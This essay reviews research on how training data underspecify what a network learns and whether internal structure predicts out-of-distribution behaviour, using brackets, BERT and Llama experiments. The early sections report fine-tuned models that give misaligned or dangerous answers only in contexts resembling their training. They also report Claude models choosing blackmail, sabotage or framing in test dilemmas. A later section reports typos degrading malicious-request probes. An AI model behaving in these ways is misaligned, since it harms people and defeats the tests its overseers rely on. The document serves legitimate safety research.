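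A single misalignment rate also hides differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. Most datasets had a matching version with the same prompts but harmless answers, and training on these versions produced almost no misalignment. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

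Some models behave well on standard tests but badly in situations that resemble their training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, each asked 100 times, so by the rule of three its misalignment rate on them is probably below 0.4%. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

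Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the training mix, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in a coding format. Training on harmless data can improve a model's test results without removing the misaligned behaviour.

### Training on cases like the test

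Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had a choice between training on situations like those in a test and training on something quite different. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned copies on different data:

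| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned rate on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored nearly the same on the test but behaved differently on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, although its training conversations never put the model itself in a dilemma.

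Training on other data also generalised to the test. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their audit covers a finite set of failures, and that even a score of 0% would not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

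Models fine-tuned on the same data can also generalise differently because of what they learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different intended values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples that were consistent with all of those values. The models adopted different values.

### The argument for understanding internal structure

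Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that testing cannot solve this problem by itself. They define alignment as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants, and their argument has four steps:

1. Developers align models mainly by choosing training data, such as examples of good answers or human preferences between answers.
2. Such data leave a model's behaviour in new situations underspecified.
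3. Even if the intended behaviour fits the data best, training may settle on a simpler rule that is slightly less accurate, as the free-energy formula allows.
4. A model's behaviour depends on its internal structure, so developers need to understand how data shape that structure and how it determines behaviour.

The experiments on coins, recipes and dilemmas support the second step. The third step is less certain because it is unclear how far the formula applies to gradient descent. The fourth step is plausible as a claim about causes, but a developer might still learn which data lead to which behaviour without studying what happens in between. Kutasov and colleagues did this when they compared training datasets, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some worked better.

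Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues first consider the objection that theoretical understanding may be unnecessary. They answer with the history of steam engines, which engineers first improved by trial and error. As engineers raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safety came to depend on a theory of heat. This history shows that theory can become necessary when a technology leaves familiar conditions, but not that AI will follow the same course. The better reason to doubt a purely empirical approach is that developers use tests to measure its success. If advice data improve behaviour on one audit, developers still have to judge whether the improvement extends to situations that no audit covers.

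The other objection is that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede this possibility, but reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models, and that larger models may be easier to understand if their representations converge. The evidence for that convergence is fairly consistent only when comparing which inputs models treat as close neighbours.

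Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient inspection of the weights can rule out every planted behaviour. But nobody deliberately hides a network's rules in ordinary training, so a partial understanding of the network could still reveal many unintended ones.

Testing behaviour on a wider range of inputs takes less work than developing a theory or inspecting the network, and it can succeed without any knowledge of internals. Moving the coin exposed the wrong goal, and changing a road trip to a fishing trip exposed the misaligned answers. In both cases, however, the researchers had designed the training data and knew which regularity to break. Developers of large models seldom know this, but they could look for candidate regularities in both the training data and the network, then test them. Knowledge of internal structure would be most valuable where it suggests a test that nobody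 would think of from the data alone.

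## Predicting generalisation from a network's internals

Li and colleagues tested whether how a network processes familiar inputs predicts how it will handle unfamiliar ones. They used the bracket task, in which the equal-count rule and the nested rule both fit the training data.

### What 270 bracket networks learned

The networks were small transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, trained with three strengths of weight decay. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, one for each pairing of five sets of starting weights with three orders of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% validation accuracy.

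The researchers then gave each network 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. A network labels all of these strings true if it follows the equal-count rule and false if it follows the nested rule. Sixty-six networks followed the equal-count rule on every string, and 61 of these had one layer. Only three followed the nested rule on every string, although 28 did so on at least 90%. Two-layer networks leaned most towards the nested rule, and three-layer networks varied the most.

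Another 18 networks followed neither rule and instead labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. They can't have relied on this first-symbol rule for the validation strings, because it mislabels about half of the false ones and would score only about 75%. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar phase during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the finished network overrides on familiar strings but not on new ones. They based this hypothesis on the networks' behaviour and did not identify the circuit.

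### Attention heads that track nesting

At the end of each string, where the network outputs its answer, Li and colleagues recorded how much weight every attention head placed on each position.

They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In the string "())())", the surplus of opening brackets after each character is 1, 0, −1, 0, −1 and −2, so the third, fifth and sixth positions are violations. A head tracks violations on this string if some threshold separates its weights on those three positions from its weights on the other three. For example, it could give every violation a weight above 0.2 and every other position a weight below 0.1, or the reverse.

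A hierarchical head is one that tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Unlike the equal-count rule, the nested rule depends on whether a string contains violations, so the researchers expected networks that follow the nested rule to have these heads.

Having a hierarchical head on validation strings was a good predictor that a network would apply the nested rule to new strings. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% applied the rule to most of the new strings. The absence of a hierarchical head was weaker evidence that a network would not apply the rule, because only 68% of the networks that applied it had such a head. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule.

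A network's training settings might predict its rule without any study of its internals. Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors on networks held out from fitting. Each score in the table is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested-rule network above a randomly chosen other network, so guessing scores 0.5. The attention statistics describe general features of the weights, such as the size of the largest weight, and are defined without reference to nesting.

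| Predictor | New runs, familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For a new run with the same settings as earlier runs, those settings were the best predictor of generalisation. When the researchers left out every network with a certain combination of depth and weight decay, the settings did little better than guessing, but the internal measures remained useful. Hierarchical heads also helped to distinguish runs with the same depth and weight decay.

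A second experiment used 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, trained to turn statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in random seed. All were perfect on validation data, but some moved the main auxiliary verb to the front and others moved whichever auxiliary came first. Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for an attention head that placed more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of validation sentences.

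They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models, and 76% of those 59 mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences. Knowing which models have the head improves predictions only slightly, however. The reported figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so predicting it for every model would be right 67% of the time. Predicting it only for models with the head would be right about 72% of the time.

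### Predictive heads that work against the rule

A head's presence can predict which rule a network follows even if the head doesn't help the network apply that rule. Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket networks needed their hierarchical heads by making every head weight all earlier positions equally. This ablation removed any tracking of violations but left the rest of the network unchanged.

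The effect of the ablation on new strings depended on the kind of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations, while sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends on a violation and otherwise favour the other positions. After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at applying the nested rule, as one would expect if the heads supported it. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at applying it, although these heads also predicted use of the rule. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

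This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used behaviour on validation strings instead, ablating either kind of head tended to weaken the nested rule. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on validation strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. The result shows that a predictive head can suppress the rule it predicts, but not that heads identified from validation strings usually do.

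Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nested rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. In the question task, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads seem neither to help nor to hinder the model.

The ablation also showed that a component with little effect on validation data can matter on other data. Equal attention lowered the bracket networks' validation accuracy by 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Validation accuracy may have fallen so little because a head with equal weights can still measure the share of opening brackets, which is enough to classify every string from the training source. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits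 that work on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere.

### Mixing the weights of two BERT models

The 100 copies of BERT allow a similar test on ordinary text, because they did about equally well on MNLI but very differently on the word-overlap sentences in HANS. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) looked for signs of this difference in the copies' weights.

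Their method, linear interpolation, mixes the weights θ of two networks A and B:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

At α = ½, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in A and B. The researchers measured the validation loss of the mixed networks as α went from 0 to 1. The two networks have a barrier between them if the loss of a mixture rises above the weighted average of their own losses:

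barrier = largest value of L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)

Juneja and colleagues first took the five copies that did best on the word-overlap sentences and the five that did worst. Mixing two copies from the same group produced no barrier, but mixing copies from different groups did. They then used only MNLI validation loss to measure the highest barrier on any part of the path between each pair of copies, and treated its height as a distance to sort the copies into two clusters automatically. A copy's position relative to the two clusters predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap sentences much better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

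The copies in the larger cluster tended to do better on these sentences, but they were more likely to treat a sentence as entailing any complete clause inside it, as if "If the pilot slept, the nurse left" entailed "The pilot slept". Juneja and colleagues conclude that the copies in the larger cluster use sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

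A barrier can also separate two networks that follow the same rule. For example, the earlier network that computes a × b × x outputs x both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a = 5.5 and b = 0.55, so the averaged network outputs about 3x. The squared-error loss used earlier therefore rises from 0 to about 2.05 at the halfway point. The BERT copies are less likely to have this problem because they all started from the same pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues also looked for a reordering of neurons that would align the copies better and found none.

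Validation performance also differed between the two clusters, so it could explain some of the predictive success. The clusters also have no labels, so someone still has to test a few members on HANS to find out which cluster's members rely on word overlap.

A developer might be able to use the method early in training to identify many of the models that will keep a shortcut. In a similar experiment on recognising paraphrases, models near the centre of a cluster moved closer to it as training continued, while some near the boundary changed clusters.

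### Where the BERT copies diverge

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) investigated which layers contain the difference. They compared the ten copies that did best on the word-overlap sentences with the ten that did worst. Using a technique called stitching, they fed the output of one copy's first layers into the remaining layers of another and measured the combined network's accuracy on MNLI.

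Joining two copies anywhere in the first three quarters of the network barely lowered accuracy. After that point, joining copies from different groups lowered it significantly, while joining copies from the same group still had almost no effect. CKA, the measure of similarity between representations, also separated the groups only in the late layers. The copies therefore seem to process sentences similarly at first and diverge when they turn the result into an answer.

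This is weaker evidence that internals can predict behaviour, because Brown and colleagues used the HANS scores to form the groups and left out the 80 copies whose scores fell in between. Juneja and colleagues had sorted copies without using those scores, which Brown and colleagues did not try to do.

### Predicting whether one answer is right

Someone using a single model may care less about its general rule than about which of its answers to trust. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

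One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found that language models solve this by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed this intermediate result properly:

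1. Using familiar examples, find the part of the model's internal activity that encodes the position of the answer.
2. Run the model on the new sentence and copy that part of its activity.
3. Insert the copy into the model while it processes other sentences that it is known to complete correctly.
4. Check how often the output changes as expected. If the copied activity means "first name", the model should give the first name in each of the other sentences.

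If the inserted activity reliably has the expected effect, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct. This prediction does not require the correct answer to that sentence.

The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, here to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, first on familiar inputs and then on altered ones.

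| Task and alteration | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with a name, names from another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Checking whether a price is in a range, new currency format | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| MMLU questions, distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |

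On familiar inputs, the probe was the best of the three methods on two of these four tasks, but it lost accuracy on all four when the inputs changed. When the researchers reworded the name sentences, it scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered conditions.

Simulation's advantage was largest where researchers already understood how the model solves the task. On MMLU, which covers subjects from law to algebra, Huang and colleagues could use only the mechanism for choosing among lettered options, and simulation was no better than confidence on familiar questions. Simulation also requires running the model several times for each answer. Huang and colleagues built their tests so that half of the answers were wrong, but the model's actual accuracy was often above 80%. A warning in ordinary use would therefore be a false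 alarm more often than these tests suggest.

Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role are the most reliable predictors, while Li and colleagues found predictive heads that the network did not need. The findings are compatible because predicting which inputs a single model will get right differs from predicting which of many networks have learned a rule. A model is likely to answer wrongly if it fails to compute a necessary intermediate result, but even a harmless by-product of learning a rule can identify the networks that learned it.

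### The geometry of image representations

Other predictors need no knowledge of the task's rules. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach to medicine, where doctors used cholesterol levels to predict heart disease before they understood the mechanism.

They studied the last representation in an image classifier before it chooses a label. Each image is a point in this space, and the images of one class form a cloud. A simple measure of how many directions the cloud occupies is the participation ratio:

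D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the points along direction i. If a cloud varies equally in four directions, D is 4. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, D is only 1.06. Chou and colleagues mainly used a related measure, effective dimension, which gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. Their second marker, utility, is low when a network has compressed its classes without making them easier to separate.

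To see whether the markers predict generalisation, Chou and colleagues trained classifiers with various designs, learning rates and weight decays on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to recognise the 100 classes of another dataset. According to their conference poster, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across five network designs. The correlation with accuracy on the original classes ranged from 0.12 to 0.76.

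A low dimension makes the original classes easier to separate, but a high one was better for new classes, probably because a network that keeps only what it needs for the original ten discards information that would help with others. The relationship holds only among well-trained networks, because networks with random weights also have very high dimensions but generalise poorly. It also does not extend to every change in data. When the researchers kept the same classes but corrupted the images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

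They then applied the markers to 20 published designs trained on ImageNet, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. If one set had clearly higher dimension and utility, they predicted it would do better on nine other image datasets. They report that 92 of 126 predictions (73%) were correct, while choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

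By the published scores, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), nearly as often as the markers. The markers' whole advantage of seven comparisons comes from one design, Wide ResNet, for which they correctly favoured the newer weights. The nine comparisons for each design are related, so the effective sample is closer to 14 than to 126. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right 62% to 76% of the time. These results are good evidence that ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which weights would transfer better, but weak evidence that the geometric markers can be used to choose between them.

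### Probes and features that stop working

An internal measure can become less accurate when the data change. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 29 datasets to train probes to distinguish malicious requests to a language model from harmless ones. On held-out requests from the same datasets, a probe ranked a malicious request above a harmless one 99.8% of the time. On datasets left out of training entirely, the figure fell to between 81% and 92%, depending on the type of probe.

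Ordinary typos also reduced the probes' detection rate. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, a simple probe detected 97.4% of malicious ones. Adding about three small typos per message reduced this to 85.4%, although the typos rarely changed the request's meaning. A typo sharply changes the model's internal activity at that point, but the effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. Reading the activity a few tokens after the end of the message recovered almost all of the lost detections, but it does not address the larger drop on unfamiliar datasets.

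Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which researchers used chat-format text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

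One reason is that an interpretation can be underspecified, just as a network can. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors. A neuron that responds to male doctors could represent the profession or the gender, and only different data, such as sentences about female doctors, could show which. A probe with excellent validation accuracy may therefore have learned a shortcut of its own.

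### When internals are more useful than direct testing

The methods need different kinds of prior knowledge:

| Method | What it requires | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | A candidate rule, and tested networks to confirm the link | Which rule a network follows |
| Interpolation between weights | Several networks with the same pretrained weights, some of them tested | Which networks behave alike |
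| Counterfactual simulation | A known mechanism and the new inputs | Whether an answer is correct |
| Geometric markers | Well-trained networks to compare | Which network transfers better to new classes |

If the candidate rules are known, testing the network's behaviour is usually easier and more reliable than inspecting its internals. Anyone who can define a hierarchical head can also write a string such as "())(" and see how the network labels it. A few examples are often enough. Ten sentences would almost always distinguish a BERT copy that answers 66% of the swapped sentences correctly from one that answers none correctly, because the first copy has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting ten independent sentences wrong.

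The general attention statistics do not require a candidate rule, but Li and colleagues still needed networks with known behaviour on new strings to train the predictor. Most predictors of this kind need such networks. They save effort only if a relationship found in some networks holds for others that are harder to test. The scores of about 0.75 on new training settings are the bracket experiment's best evidence that a relationship can hold in this way.

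Internals have a clearer advantage when new inputs are available without correct answers. Counterfactual simulation can then flag the network's doubtful answers for a person to check. When internals are used only to suggest which inputs to test, the interpretation can sometimes be wrong, because testing those inputs will show whether it was right.

### Designing a convincing test

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To meet these standards, researchers would have to choose the internal measure, its threshold and the new data before seeing how the networks behave on those data. Otherwise, they could try many heads, layers and similarity measures and report the one that happened to work. Chou and colleagues came close to meeting these standards. They found their markers in small networks and then applied them to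 published ones, but they also compared several alternatives on the published networks.

The test should use networks that were not used to develop the measure, including some with different settings or designs. In the bracket experiment, the training settings looked like an excellent predictor until the researchers tested them on settings they had left out. An internal measure could fail in the same way on a new family of models.

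The baselines should include the training settings, a fixed guess such as always choosing the older weights, a direct test on a few new examples, and validation loss. Li and colleagues matched their networks on validation accuracy but did not report loss as a competing predictor. If an internal measure predicts behaviour only because it tracks small differences in loss, it adds no information beyond the loss, which developers already measure.

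The BERT copies would suit such a test. A researcher could cluster half of them by the barriers between their weights, test three members of each cluster on HANS, and record a predicted HANS score for every copy in the other half. To measure how much the weights add, the researcher could compare these predictions with ones based on MNLI loss and ones based on ten HANS sentences per copy.
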